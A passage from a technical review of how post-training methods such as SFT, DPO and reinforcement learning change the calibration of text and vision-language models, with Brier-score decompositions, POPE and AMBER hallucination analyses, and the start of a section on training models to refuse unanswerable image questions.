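| InternVL3 size | Average score before MPO | Average score after | MMMU before | MMMU after |
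|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 24.6 | 25.1 | 43.4 | 43.4 |
| 2B | 30.7 | 32.4 | 49.1 | 48.6 |
| 8B | 41.4 | 44.3 | 61.9 | 62.7 |
| 9B | 41.6 | 43.1 | 59.0 | 57.7 |
| 14B | 46.2 | 49.9 | 67.1 | 67.1 |
| 38B | 48.3 | 52.8 | 69.3 | 70.1 |
| 78B | 50.5 | 54.6 | 72.2 | 72.2 |

The average score rose at every size. Zhu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the training method, because the data for MPO was a subset of the data for SFT. But MPO includes an SFT loss, and the comparison doesn't include a model given the same amount of extra SFT alone, so some of the gain could come from that loss.

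The MMMU scores would make a good test of calibration because, at three model sizes, accuracy was exactly the same before and after MPO. The uncertainty term of the Brier score was therefore unchanged ($0.722 \times 0.278 = 0.201$ for the 78-billion-parameter model). Any change in the Brier score would come from the reliability and resolution terms, and a ten-point rise in average confidence would shift the gap between confidence and accuracy by ten points.

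## Controlled experiments on text-only models

DPO uses the same loss for the language model inside a VLM as for a text-only model, with the image as extra context. Researchers have separated the training stages much more cleanly in text-only models, partly because some developers publish a checkpoint after each stage. Text experiments can therefore show which stage changes a model's confidence, but they can't show how well that confidence reflects what is in an image.

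OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 plotted confidence against accuracy before and after post-training. The pre-trained model was well calibrated, and the post-trained model was clearly worse. Xiao and colleagues credit this as the first observation of this loss of calibration. The plots show only the models before and after all post-training, so they don't separate the effect of SFT from that of RLHF.

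### Three kinds of training on the same data

In March 2026, Xie and colleagues published an experiment that compares the training methods directly. They started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter text model, and trained separate copies with SFT, DPO and GRPO. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and favours those that score above the group's average. All three copies trained for 1,600 steps on data from the same seven tasks.

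For tasks with a fixed set of labels, Xie and colleagues measured token confidence in the chosen label. For trivia and mathematics questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and took the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". The averages over the seven tasks were:

| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
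| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |

Xie and colleagues attribute the fall in ECE after DPO to higher accuracy. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, and on most tasks its confidence was close to 1 for nearly every answer. The ECE of such a model is almost the same as its error rate, so any training that raises accuracy also lowers ECE. The fall therefore need not contradict the claim that DPO makes models overconfident.

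In each preference pair, the preferred answer was the SFT label. The rejected answer was a random wrong label for classification and self-evaluation, and an empty string for trivia and mathematics. None of the pairs recorded a human preference. The experiment therefore tests the DPO loss on pairs that mostly show which answer is correct, whereas ordinary preference data also reflect preferences about style and tone.

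SFT also covered twice as many questions as DPO, because each step used 32 examples rather than 16 pairs, and its learning rate was twice as high. DPO used a $\beta$ of 0.05, which is low enough to allow large changes in probability.

### The Brier score before and after DPO

Xie and colleagues also published the average confidence and accuracy in ten bins for each task, enough to estimate the terms of the Brier score. Of the seven tasks, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, is the closest to asking a VLM whether an object is in a picture. Its bins are below, in order of confidence.

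| Tenth of answers | Confidence before | Accuracy before | Confidence after DPO | Accuracy after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.939 | 0.551 | 0.969 | 0.581 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.645 | 1.000 | 0.758 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.728 | 1.000 | 0.920 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.795 | 1.000 | 0.948 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.881 | 1.000 | 0.933 |
| 6 | 1.000 | 0.920 | 1.000 | 0.954 |
| 7 | 1.000 | 0.963 | 1.000 | 0.948 |
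| 8 | 1.000 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 0.963 |
| 9 | 1.000 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.960 |
| 10 (highest) | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.951 |

Xie and colleagues state that the bins have equal numbers of answers, so each has a weight of 0.1. These weights reproduce the published ECE of 0.149 before DPO and 0.105 after. The table doesn't include bin counts, but the accuracies fit 327 answers per bin, since 180 out of 327 is 55.05%, the published figure for the first bin.

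Before DPO, the reliability term is

$$0.1\,(0.388^2 + 0.355^2 + 0.272^2 + 0.205^2 + 0.119^2 + 0.080^2 + 0.037^2 + 0.024^2 + 0.009^2 + 0.003^2) = 0.042$$

and after DPO it is

$$0.1\,(0.388^2 + 0.242^2 + 0.080^2 + 0.052^2 + 0.067^2 + 0.046^2 + 0.052^2 + 0.037^2 + 0.040^2 + 0.049^2) = 0.023$$

Overall accuracy rose from 0.845 to 0.892. Before DPO, the first bin contributes $0.1\,(0.551 - 0.845)^2 = 0.0087$ to resolution, and all ten add up to 0.023. After DPO they add up to 0.014. The uncertainty term falls from $0.845 \times 0.155 = 0.131$ to $0.892 \times 0.108 = 0.097$. The Brier scores are therefore

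$$0.042 - 0.023 + 0.131 = 0.150 \quad\text{before}, \qquad 0.023 - 0.014 + 0.097 = 0.106 \quad\text{after}$$

The same calculation for two other tasks, with SFT for comparison, gives these results:

| Task and model | Accuracy | Reliability term | Resolution | Uncertainty term | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, before | 0.845 | 0.042 | 0.023 | 0.131 | 0.150 | −0.14 |
| BoolQ, DPO | 0.892 | 0.023 | 0.014 | 0.097 | 0.106 | −0.10 |
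| BoolQ, SFT | 0.893 | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.095 | 0.079 | 0.17 |
| CommonsenseQA, before | 0.783 | 0.063 | 0.036 | 0.170 | 0.196 | −0.16 |
| CommonsenseQA, DPO | 0.818 | 0.053 | 0.030 | 0.149 | 0.172 | −0.16 |
| CommonsenseQA, SFT | 0.835 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.138 | 0.106 | 0.23 |
| TriviaQA, before | 0.542 | 0.105 | 0.081 | 0.248 | 0.272 | −0.10 |
| TriviaQA, DPO | 0.533 | 0.036 | 0.100 | 0.249 | 0.185 | 0.26 |
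| TriviaQA, SFT | 0.525 | 0.003 | 0.128 | 0.249 | 0.124 | 0.50 |

These figures are approximate because they ignore variation in confidence within each bin. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the Brier score improved after DPO but skill didn't change, so the whole improvement came from higher accuracy. Resolution fell slightly, by little more than one standard error.

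On BoolQ, resolution fell by about three standard errors. DPO fixed many errors in the middle of the confidence range, and overall accuracy rose by almost five percentage points, but the highest confidence became less trustworthy. In the most confident tenth, the number of wrong answers rose from 1 to 16 out of 327. This tenth also became less accurate in five of the other six tasks, though in some by only an answer or two.

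On TriviaQA, DPO had the opposite effect. Reliability and resolution both improved, and the gap between average confidence and accuracy fell from 18 percentage points to almost zero. Confidence on this task is the model's judgment of whether its own answer is correct, and the DPO pairs included correct and incorrect judgments. DPO can therefore improve both parts of the Brier score when the pairs directly teach the model to recognize its mistakes, though SFT on the same judgments still did better.

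On BoolQ, the SFT and DPO models reached almost the same accuracy, so their Brier scores are easy to compare. The DPO model's score is worse by 0.027. About 86% of that difference comes from the reliability term, which recalibration can reduce, and about 9% comes from lower resolution, which recalibration can't restore.

Recalibrating such a model requires keeping the unrounded probabilities. Nine of the ten bins have an average confidence that rounds to 1.000, so their order depends on digits after the third decimal place. If a system stored only three decimals, these bins would merge, and resolution on BoolQ would fall from 0.023 to about 0.010 for the starting model and from 0.014 to about 0.011 for the DPO model.

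Xie and colleagues cite the fall in average AUROC, from 0.806 to 0.785, as evidence that DPO weakened the link between confidence and correctness. Nearly all of that fall comes from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, where AUROC dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. The average over the other six tasks stayed at about 0.81, with a clear loss on BoolQ and gains on TriviaQA and HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test. DPO's effect on resolution seems to have varied by task.

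### DPO after supervised fine-tuning

Applying DPO after SFT is a better test of the usual training order. In *CATTO*, Parikh, Sai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B this way as a baseline for their own calibration method. They used five datasets and averaged each result over five random splits.

| Test set | Accuracy, SFT | Accuracy, DPO | ECE, SFT | ECE, DPO | ECE when trained on MMLU, SFT | ECE when trained on MMLU, DPO |
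|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 62.9% | 65.4% | 0.217 | 0.194 | 0.398 | 0.406 |
| SNLI | 72.4% | 75.4% | 0.252 | 0.267 | 0.185 | 0.177 |
| ANLI | 71.2% | 72.0% | 0.247 | 0.247 | 0.174 | 0.233 |
| TLDR | 62.2% | 63.9% | 0.281 | 0.285 | 0.335 | 0.351 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.4% | 73.4% | 0.258 | 0.259 | 0.199 | 0.231 |

When models were trained and tested on the same dataset, DPO changed ECE by less than 0.001 on average. When they were trained on MMLU and tested on five other datasets, DPO raised ECE on four of them, and the average increase across all five was 0.021. On ANLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy and ECE both rose by 6 percentage points. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level before and after DPO, its average confidence must have risen by about 12 points.

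These transferred models had low accuracy. On RewardBench 2 it was 10.7% after SFT and 16.3% after DPO, which suggests that the models often failed to answer in the right format. Part of the change in ECE may therefore reflect the answer format.

Confidence can also lose useful information even when ECE changes little. Parikh and colleagues had each model produce several answers to a question and kept the one with the highest confidence. With eight answers per question, the SFT model's accuracy was 72.5% on SNLI and 71.4% on CommonsenseQA, while the DPO model's was 68.5% and 67.5%. The DPO model was more accurate than the SFT model on both datasets when each gave only one answer, so its confidence must have become worse at identifying the best of several. This test measures how confidence ranks answers to the same question, whereas AUROC usually compares answers to different questions.

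Both experiments used Qwen3-4B, but calibration after SFT differed greatly. On CommonsenseQA, Xie and colleagues found an ECE of 0.014, while Parikh and colleagues found 0.258. This is likely because the two experiments measured confidence at different points. Xie and colleagues trained the model to give the label directly on this task, whereas Parikh and colleagues trained it to write out its reasoning first, using examples from DeepSeek-R1. When the model reasons first, its own text has usually determined the answer before it reaches the label. The ECE of 0.258 is close to the model's error rate of 0.276, as one would expect if it assigned a probability close to 1 to nearly every label it gave.

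Xiao and colleagues measured released models after preference training. Their DPO-trained Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu had an ECE of 0.195 on 2,000 questions from three multiple-choice tests, with an accuracy of 62.3%, and an ECE of 0.121 on a fourth test. The other two DPO models gave similar results:

| Model | Accuracy, three tests | ECE, three tests | ECE, fourth test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 62.3% | 0.195 | 0.121 |
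| OLMo 2 7B | 62.1% | 0.156 | 0.133 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.3% | 0.201 | 0.132 |

These numbers probably overstate how badly calibrated DPO models usually are, because Xiao and colleagues chose models for their poor calibration. They left out Meta's own post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, which was reasonably well calibrated in their tests. They plotted the Tulu model's ECE after pre-training, SFT and DPO, but reported numerical values only for the final stage.

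### Confident errors in the Tülu 3 models

Tülu 3 is an open training recipe that turns Llama-3.1-8B into a chat model, with public checkpoints after SFT, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked each version the same 22,267 factual questions in September 2026. They counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95.

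| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 6.5% | 0.28% (63 answers) | 4% |
| After SFT | 13.3% | 1.16% (258) | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.79% (621) | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.83% (852) | 13% |

Huang and colleagues emphasize the number of confident errors, which was almost ten times as high after DPO as before any post-training. Most of that increase came from the model giving many more confident answers, both right and wrong. The last column is more relevant to calibration, because no more than 5% of answers given at 95% confidence or more should be wrong. The pre-trained model met that standard, and SFT and DPO each raised the error rate among these answers by about four percentage points.

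Answers averaged between 2.5 and 3.5 tokens at every stage, so changes in length explain little of this. Huang and colleagues don't give an ECE for each stage, and the threshold of 0.95 leaves out most answers. Still, this is good evidence that preference training can add to the overconfidence SFT has already caused.

In another experiment from the same paper, Huang and colleagues ran DPO on an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B for ten passes through 3,000 preference pairs. ECE was 0.282 after one pass, 0.354 after five and 0.410 after ten. Accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%, which can account for about 0.047 of the 0.128 rise in ECE. If the model was overconfident throughout, the rest came from higher confidence. Most developers use far fewer passes, and the first pass increased the number of confident errors only from 1,615 to 1,630.

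The paper's inconsistencies call for some caution. The pre-trained Mistral-7B makes 97 confident errors in one table and 63 in another. Its accuracy on the two question sets combined is 52.3% in the main results, but an appendix lists 28.5% and 45.1% for the separate sets, which can't average to 52.3%. The counts and percentages in the Tülu 3 results do agree.

### Evidence that SFT does the damage

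An earlier study reached a different conclusion about which training stage harms calibration. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on instructions (SFT) and then applied RLHF. They measured calibration on predicting the next word of ordinary text, naming people and things in Wikipedia sentences, and answering MMLU questions. SFT made calibration worse with each pass through the data, and three subsequent passes of RLHF caused no significant further harm.

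SFT on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and answers generated by a GPT model, harmed calibration more than SFT on a set written by volunteers, even when both sets were cut to the same size. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is because Alpaca's answers are too alike. On MMLU, the first pass through the volunteers' data improved calibration, but later passes worsened it. SFT therefore doesn't always help calibration, despite the good results in the Qwen3-4B experiment.

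Vicuna-7B supports their view that SFT alone can cause overconfidence. Xiao and colleagues list it as an RLHF model and report an ECE of 0.142. But its developers trained it with SFT on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, so its poor calibration can't come from preference training of its own.

Other stage-by-stage results suggest that preference training can harm calibration. In *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, He, Cui and colleagues (2023) followed two models through training and tested them on MMLU. As Mistral-7B was trained into the chat model Zephyr, its average confidence stayed the same during SFT and rose sharply during DPO. The SFT version was the only post-trained model in the study that stayed as well calibrated as its pre-trained version. In AlpacaFarm, which applies SFT and RLHF to LLaMA-7B, confidence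 rose at every stage.

### What explains the disagreement

How much preference optimization increases overconfidence depends largely on the starting model. Confidence can't rise above 1, so a model that is already very overconfident has little room to become more so.

| Experiment | Model before preference training | Effect of preference training |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, Zephyr | Still well calibrated after SFT | Sharp rise in confidence |
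| Huang and colleagues, Tülu 3 | 8% of confident answers wrong | Rises to 12% |
| Parikh and colleagues, same dataset | ECE of 0.22 to 0.28 | Almost no change in average ECE |
| Xie and colleagues | Confidence near 1 on most answers | ECE falls as accuracy rises |
| Zhu and colleagues | Poorly calibrated after SFT on Alpaca | No significant change |

DPO harmed calibration most where it was best before training. The ten-pass experiment is a partial exception, since ECE kept rising from an already high 0.282. Poor initial calibration seems to hide the effect of a short training run, but a long run can still make it worse.

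Training with LoRA may also affect calibration. Zhu and colleagues ran RLHF with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. In their SFT experiments, LoRA kept calibration nearly constant from one pass to the next, often within 0.001. Their RLHF result may therefore be due more to LoRA than to RLHF. But He and colleagues also used LoRA in a small DPO experiment and still produced strong overconfidence, so LoRA doesn't always preserve calibration.

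An experiment by He et al. suggests that the preference data can also cause overconfidence. They trained LLaMA-7B on simple multiple-choice questions, such as which of four options contains a given word. In one version, the preferred and rejected answers made the same choice in different formats, for example "(A)" and "It's (A)". In the other, they made different choices in the same format. After training on the first version, the model's calibration on MMLU stayed close to that of the pre-trained model when the prompt included examples. The second version produced the worst overconfidence of all the methods they tried, even though the training questions were unrelated to MMLU. Preference data that mostly reward style might therefore harm calibration less than data that repeatedly mark one answer as right.

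The choice of confidence measure explains some of the disagreement about SFT but less of the disagreement about DPO. Huang and colleagues and He and colleagues both studied the series of models from Mistral-7B to Zephyr. SFT left the probabilities of multiple-choice options unchanged. It cut the number of confident errors from 186 to 13, which suggests more caution, but the SFT model's answers were three to four times as long, and longer answers are less likely to have an average confidence above 0.95. SFT also lowered the entropy of the first token, a measure of uncertainty, from 3.15 to 1.98, which suggests more confidence. DPO raised confidence on all three measures. Confident errors rose from 13 to 655, and first-token entropy fell from 1.98 to 0.70.

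For models that reason before answering, it also matters when confidence is measured. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (July 2026), Li, Du and colleagues compared three methods of training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems: SFT, reinforcement learning, and on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns from a stronger model's probabilities for each token. They measured confidence by how strongly the model's probabilities favour a few tokens.

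Before any reasoning, the AUROC for predicting from a model's confidence which problems it would solve was 0.594 for the starting model, 0.526 after SFT, 0.644 after distillation and 0.320 after reinforcement learning. Because 0.320 is below 0.5, the reinforcement learning model tended to be more confident on problems it would fail. After the reasoning was complete, that model did best. Li and colleagues sampled many solutions and compared a majority vote among all of them with a vote among only the most confident 10%. Restricting the vote raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8% for the reinforcement learning model but lowered it from 59.8% to 54.4% for the SFT model.

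Li and colleagues didn't include DPO or measure ECE, and their averages are noisy because three of the four test sets are small competition exams. But the same reversal appears on MATH500, which has 500 problems. The reinforcement learning model had an AUROC of 0.255 before reasoning, yet filtering its finished solutions by confidence raised accuracy from 83.2% to 86.7%. Two studies of the same model could therefore reach opposite conclusions about its confidence if one measured it before reasoning and the other after.

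### What may not carry over to images

All these experiments give the model the question and any supporting passage as exact text. A VLM can also fail because the image is blurred, the object is too small or the visual encoder has lost a detail. A well-calibrated VLM should be less confident in these cases, which the text experiments don't test. It is especially uncertain whether the SFT result on Qwen3-4B holds for images. SFT can teach a model how often it answers a kind of question correctly, but the model can't assign different confidence to clear and doubtful cases if their visual tokens are the same.

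Text patterns also play a different role in text-only models than in VLMs. In BoolQ, the passage contains the evidence, so a model that learns from text is learning the task. A VLM that relies on the wording of the question instead of the picture may appear well calibrated on a benchmark with the same balance of answers as its training data, but poorly calibrated on one with a different balance. Replacing the image with a blank one can expose this reliance, and text-only experiments have no equivalent test.

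The preference pairs also differ. Xie and colleagues used random labels and empty strings as the rejected responses, while preference pairs about images often contain two long descriptions that differ in a few details. Some of those details concern what is in the picture, and others only how to describe it. The experiment with formats and choices suggests that differences in content would affect confidence in multiple-choice answers more than differences in wording, but He and colleagues tested only short text answers.

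Many VLM developers also use MPO, which adds an SFT loss to DPO. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, SFT on correct labels greatly improved calibration, while DPO left the model overconfident. MPO might therefore do less harm than DPO alone. However, the preferred answers in MPO data include long explanations, and the models that Parikh and colleagues trained on written reasoning were poorly calibrated after SFT alone.

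## Object-presence questions and refusals

Most papers on preference training for VLMs report no confidence values, but many report results on yes-or-no questions about images. A model answers "yes" when its probability for "yes" exceeds its probability for "no". Each answer therefore shows whether the probability of "yes" was above or below a threshold, but not by how much. Decisions about whether to issue a tornado warning give the same kind of data, and meteorologists score them with a two-by-two table.

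### Hits, misses and false alarms

For the question of whether an object is in an image, the table has four cells:

| | Object present | Object absent |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers "yes" | Hit | False alarm |
| Model answers "no" | Miss | Correct "no" |

The hit rate $h$, also called recall in machine learning, is the share of present objects for which the model answers "yes". The false-alarm rate $f$ is the share of absent objects for which the model answers "yes". Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct.

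Frequency bias is the number of "yes" answers divided by the number of questions whose right answer is "yes". A value below 1 means that the model says "yes" too rarely. The Peirce skill score, which the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed in 1884 for tornado forecasts, is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate:

$$h - f = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}} - \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{false alarms} + \text{correct "no"}}$$

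A perfect model scores 1, while a model that always says "yes", always says "no" or answers at random scores 0. If the correct answer to half the questions is "yes", the score equals twice the accuracy, minus 1.

A stricter threshold for saying "yes" lowers both rates, and the Peirce score can rise or fall as a result even if the model separates present from absent objects as well as before. Signal detection theory offers a check on this:

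$$d' = z(h) - z(f)$$

$z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84) \approx 1$. If the model's scores for present and absent objects follow two normal curves of equal width, $d'$ is the distance between their means in standard deviations and does not depend on the threshold.

### POPE before and after DPO

POPE is a widely used benchmark that consists of questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" about COCO photographs. It has three sets of 3,000 questions, and the answer to half of them is "yes" (Jayakumar and Thilak, 2026, *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*). For the other half, the random set uses absent objects picked at random, the popular set uses common ones, and the adversarial set uses ones that often appear alongside something in the picture, such as skis in a photograph of a snowboard. When Jayakumar and Thilak tested LLaVA-1.5-7B,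 its hits hardly differed between the random and adversarial sets (1,191 and 1,174), but its false alarms rose from 43 to 182 and its Peirce score fell from 0.77 to 0.66.

In *Beyond Seeing*, Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) trained the same model with standard DPO ($\beta = 0.1$) for one pass through 8,386 preference pairs aimed at reducing hallucination. On the adversarial set, precision rose from 89.92% to 90.63% and recall fell from 79.13% to 78.07%. The whole table can be worked out from these percentages. Before DPO, the model had $0.7913 \times 1{,}500 = 1{,}187$ hits. It gave $1{,}187 / 0.8992 = 1{,}320$ "yes" answers, so 133 of them were false alarms. The same steps give the second column.

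| | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 1,187 | 1,171 |
| Misses | 313 | 329 |
| False alarms | 133 | 121 |
| Correct "no" | 1,367 | 1,379 |
| Frequency bias | 1,320 / 1,500 = 0.880 | 1,292 / 1,500 = 0.861 |
| Peirce score | 0.791 − 0.089 = 0.703 | 0.781 − 0.081 = 0.700 |
| $d'$ | 2.16 | 2.18 |

DPO removed 12 false alarms but also lost 16 hits, so the model got four fewer answers right out of 3,000. The model already answered "yes" too rarely, and after DPO it did so even less often, but it was no better at telling present objects from absent ones. Two variants of DPO that account for the severity of hallucinations had Peirce scores of 0.701 and 0.699. Alqahtani and colleagues give no margins of error, and differences this small are hard to interpret.

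These counts show that the threshold moved, but not whether the model's confidence is calibrated. After DPO, 90.6% of the "yes" answers and 80.7% of the "no" answers were right, so a calibrated model's confidence would average about 0.91 in "yes" and 0.81 in "no". A model that averaged 0.99 in both could produce the same counts while being overconfident by 8 and 18 points. Before DPO, the calibrated averages were almost the same, at 0.90 and 0.81. If the model was calibrated then, any clear rise in its average confidence would have made it overconfident.

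Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the way researchers extract answers can affect the scores more than training does. Jayakumar and Thilak describe a shortcut that compares the probabilities of two lowercase tokens for "yes" and "no". LLaVA-1.5-7B never produced either token in 9,000 answers, because it begins its answers with a capitalized "Yes" or "No" preceded by a space. On the adversarial set, the shortcut turned 924 of the model's 1,644 "no" answers into "yes". Frequency bias rose from 0.90 to 1.52 and the Peirce score fell from 0.66 to 0.40, although the model had not changed. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is the main score usually reported for POPE, fell only from 0.82 to 0.76. None of the six papers that Jayakumar and Thilak surveyed states how it extracted answers.

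### Methods that lose or gain skill

Many papers give only accuracy and F1, or accuracy and precision. On a test that is half "yes", either pair determines the hit rate. With accuracy $a$ and precision $p$,

$$h = \frac{F_1\,(1-a)}{1-F_1} \qquad\text{or}\qquad h = \frac{p\,(2a-1)}{2p-1}$$

and the false-alarm rate is $h - (2a - 1)$.

*Aligning with Your Own Voice* (Lim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares LLaVA-1.5-7B with three preference-trained models. LLaVA-RLHF was trained by reinforcement learning from a reward model, while SENTINEL and AVES-DPO, the paper's own method, use preference pairs made from the model's own answers. Averaged over the three POPE sets, accuracy was 85.3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 81.7% for LLaVA-RLHF, 85.0% for SENTINEL and 85.4% for AVES-DPO. The table below gives the adversarial results, with rates calculated from accuracy and F1.

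| Model | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Frequency bias | Peirce score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 82.9% | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 78.9% | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| SENTINEL | 82.7% | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| AVES-DPO | 83.7% | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

LLaVA-RLHF has fewer hits and more false alarms than LLaVA-1.5-7B, which a shift in the threshold for answering "yes" can't explain. But LLaVA-RLHF came out in September 2023, shortly before LLaVA-1.5, so LLaVA-1.5 can't be its starting checkpoint. Some of the gap may come from different starting models rather than reinforcement learning.

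AVES-DPO shows why $d'$ is useful. The model answered "yes" much less often, and its Peirce score hardly changed. But its false-alarm rate fell enough to raise $d'$ from 1.92 to 2.10, which suggests that it distinguished present from absent objects better but applied a stricter threshold for answering "yes". The evidence is modest. AVES-DPO answered 24 more questions correctly than LLaVA-1.5-7B on the adversarial set and 15 fewer on the random set. If two models disagree on 300 of 3,000 questions, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 17.

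*Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026) reports a larger gain. CHiP, a form of DPO that uses preferences about both text and images, raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE from 84.9% to 88.1% and its precision from 89.1% to 92.2%. If the test was balanced, the hit rate rose from 0.80 to 0.83 and the false-alarm rate fell from 0.10 to 0.07. The Peirce score would then have improved from 0.70 to 0.76 with almost no change in frequency bias, which would mean a gain in skill rather than a shift in threshold.

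In the same results, DPO made LLaVA-NeXT answer "yes" more often. Precision fell from 90.3% to 84.3% while accuracy stayed at about 85%, so frequency bias would have risen from 0.88 to 1.03 with no gain in skill. However, the figures in *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* for ordinary DPO on LLaVA-1.5 and for another method, HALVA, can't be right for a balanced test, because they imply hit rates above 1. CHiP's gain therefore needs confirmation from a study that publishes all four counts.

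### Fewer hallucinations, fewer objects

An open description has no fixed list of questions, so there is no natural way to count correct "no" answers or compute a Peirce score. Researchers instead report how much of what the model mentions is wrong and how much of the image's content it mentions. AMBER, a benchmark with about 1,000 images for description, reports the share of descriptions that contain a hallucination and coverage, the share of the objects present that the model names. A model can reduce hallucinations by naming fewer objects, much as a forecaster can reduce false alarms by issuing fewer warnings.

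*PEA-DPO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports this for its own method, mPEA-DPO, and describes the resulting model as slightly conservative. *LPOI* (Pesaran zadeh, Oh and Kim, 2025) reports the opposite for ordinary DPO, which increased both coverage and the share of descriptions with a hallucination. The table gives AMBER results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, except in the last row, which is for LLaVA-1.5.

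| Method | Reported in | Descriptions with a hallucination | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Alqahtani and colleagues | 35.9% to 25.2% | 51.7% to 49.9% |
| AVES-DPO | Lim and colleagues | 32.5% to 12.6% | 50.5% to 40.8% |
| mPEA-DPO | Feng and colleagues | 36.4% to 10.3% | 51.0% to 46.7% |
| DPO | Pesaran zadeh and colleagues | 31.9% to 33.7% | 49.8% to 53.2% |
| mDPO | Pesaran zadeh and colleagues | 31.9% to 27.5% | 49.8% to 52.5% |
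| LPOI | Pesaran zadeh and colleagues | 31.9% to 26.4% | 49.8% to 51.9% |
| CHiP | *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* | 40.4% to 19.9% | 50.1% to 57.3% |

The last three methods improved both measures, so preference training doesn't have to worsen one to improve the other. mDPO and LPOI compare images as well as answers. mDPO uses a cropped image as the worse one. LPOI gradually hides an important object and trains the model to assign a lower probability to a sentence about it as less of the object remains visible. Their results fit the earlier argument that pairs that differ only in text let a model lower its loss without using the image. But mPEA-DPO also compares images and still lowered coverage, so image comparisons don't guarantee an improvement in both measures.

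As preference data increases, coverage can keep falling even when hallucination barely improves. When Lim and colleagues increased the number of AVES-DPO pairs from 600 to 5,200, the share of descriptions with a hallucination on Object HalBench, a set of COCO photographs, fell from 38.6% to 12.2%, while AMBER coverage fell from 48.3% to 40.8%. With 10,900 pairs, the share with a hallucination fell only to 10.6%, while coverage fell to 37.8%.

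Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, measured how much of the fall in hallucination comes from naming fewer objects. The study tested four public preference-trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 COCO photographs. The original model named 3.2 kinds of object per description and covered 80.5% of those present. RLAIF-V, a version trained on feedback from another AI model, named 2.2 and covered 68.4%, although its descriptions were slightly longer. Hallucinated objects made up 3.39% of its object mentions, down from 14.39% for the original model.

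Lee then made the original model end its descriptions earlier, until it covered as few objects as RLAIF-V. This required no training, only adding a constant to the score of the token that ends the text. The original model's share of hallucinated mentions fell to about 7.6%. Stopping early therefore reproduced 61% of RLAIF-V's improvement and left about 4 percentage points unexplained. For two other versions, CHAIR-DPO and CSR, it reproduced 77% and 86%. On AMBER, it reproduced only 20% of RLAIF-V's improvement, compared with 64% for CHAIR-DPO and 103% for CSR.

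The lost objects mostly came late in the original descriptions. RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR omitted 3% to 7% of the real objects that the original model had named in the first third of its list, but 36% to 51% of those in the last third. Making the three versions write longer descriptions recovered only 2% to 9% of the lost coverage, because nearly all the added mentions repeated objects already in the text. Preference training therefore changed which objects the models would name, as well as when they stopped writing.

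None of the four versions significantly improved a score that weighs wrong objects against missed ones. Similarly, Alqahtani and colleagues found that DPO cut hallucinated descriptions on AMBER by almost a third but did not make the model better at judging whether an object was present on POPE. If a model leaves out the objects it is least sure of, the average accuracy of its remaining statements rises even if its probabilities are unchanged. A study that measures calibration only on the objects a model names could therefore find an improvement that comes entirely from dropping difficult cases.

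### Refusal after preference training

Some questions can't be answered from the image, and a model should refuse them. One can score refusals with the same two-by-two table, where a hit is refusing an unanswerable question and a false alarm is refusing an answerable one.

In October 2026, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, compared ways of training VLMs to refuse. They trained three released models on 10,000 examples from MoHoBench, a benchmark of visually unanswerable questions, and tested them on 900 others about 176 images. Some of these questions depend on context outside the picture or assume something false about it. Others are vague, subjective or philosophical. Besides SFT and DPO, they used ORPO, which adds a preference term to SFT, and SimPO, which trains on preferences without a reference model. The refusal rates with no instruction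 to refuse were:

| Further training | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 26.6% | 34.7% |
| SFT | 87.7% | 90.3% | 94.9% |
| DPO | 40.4% | 31.1% | 88.7% |
| ORPO | 83.9% | 87.3% | 94.2% |
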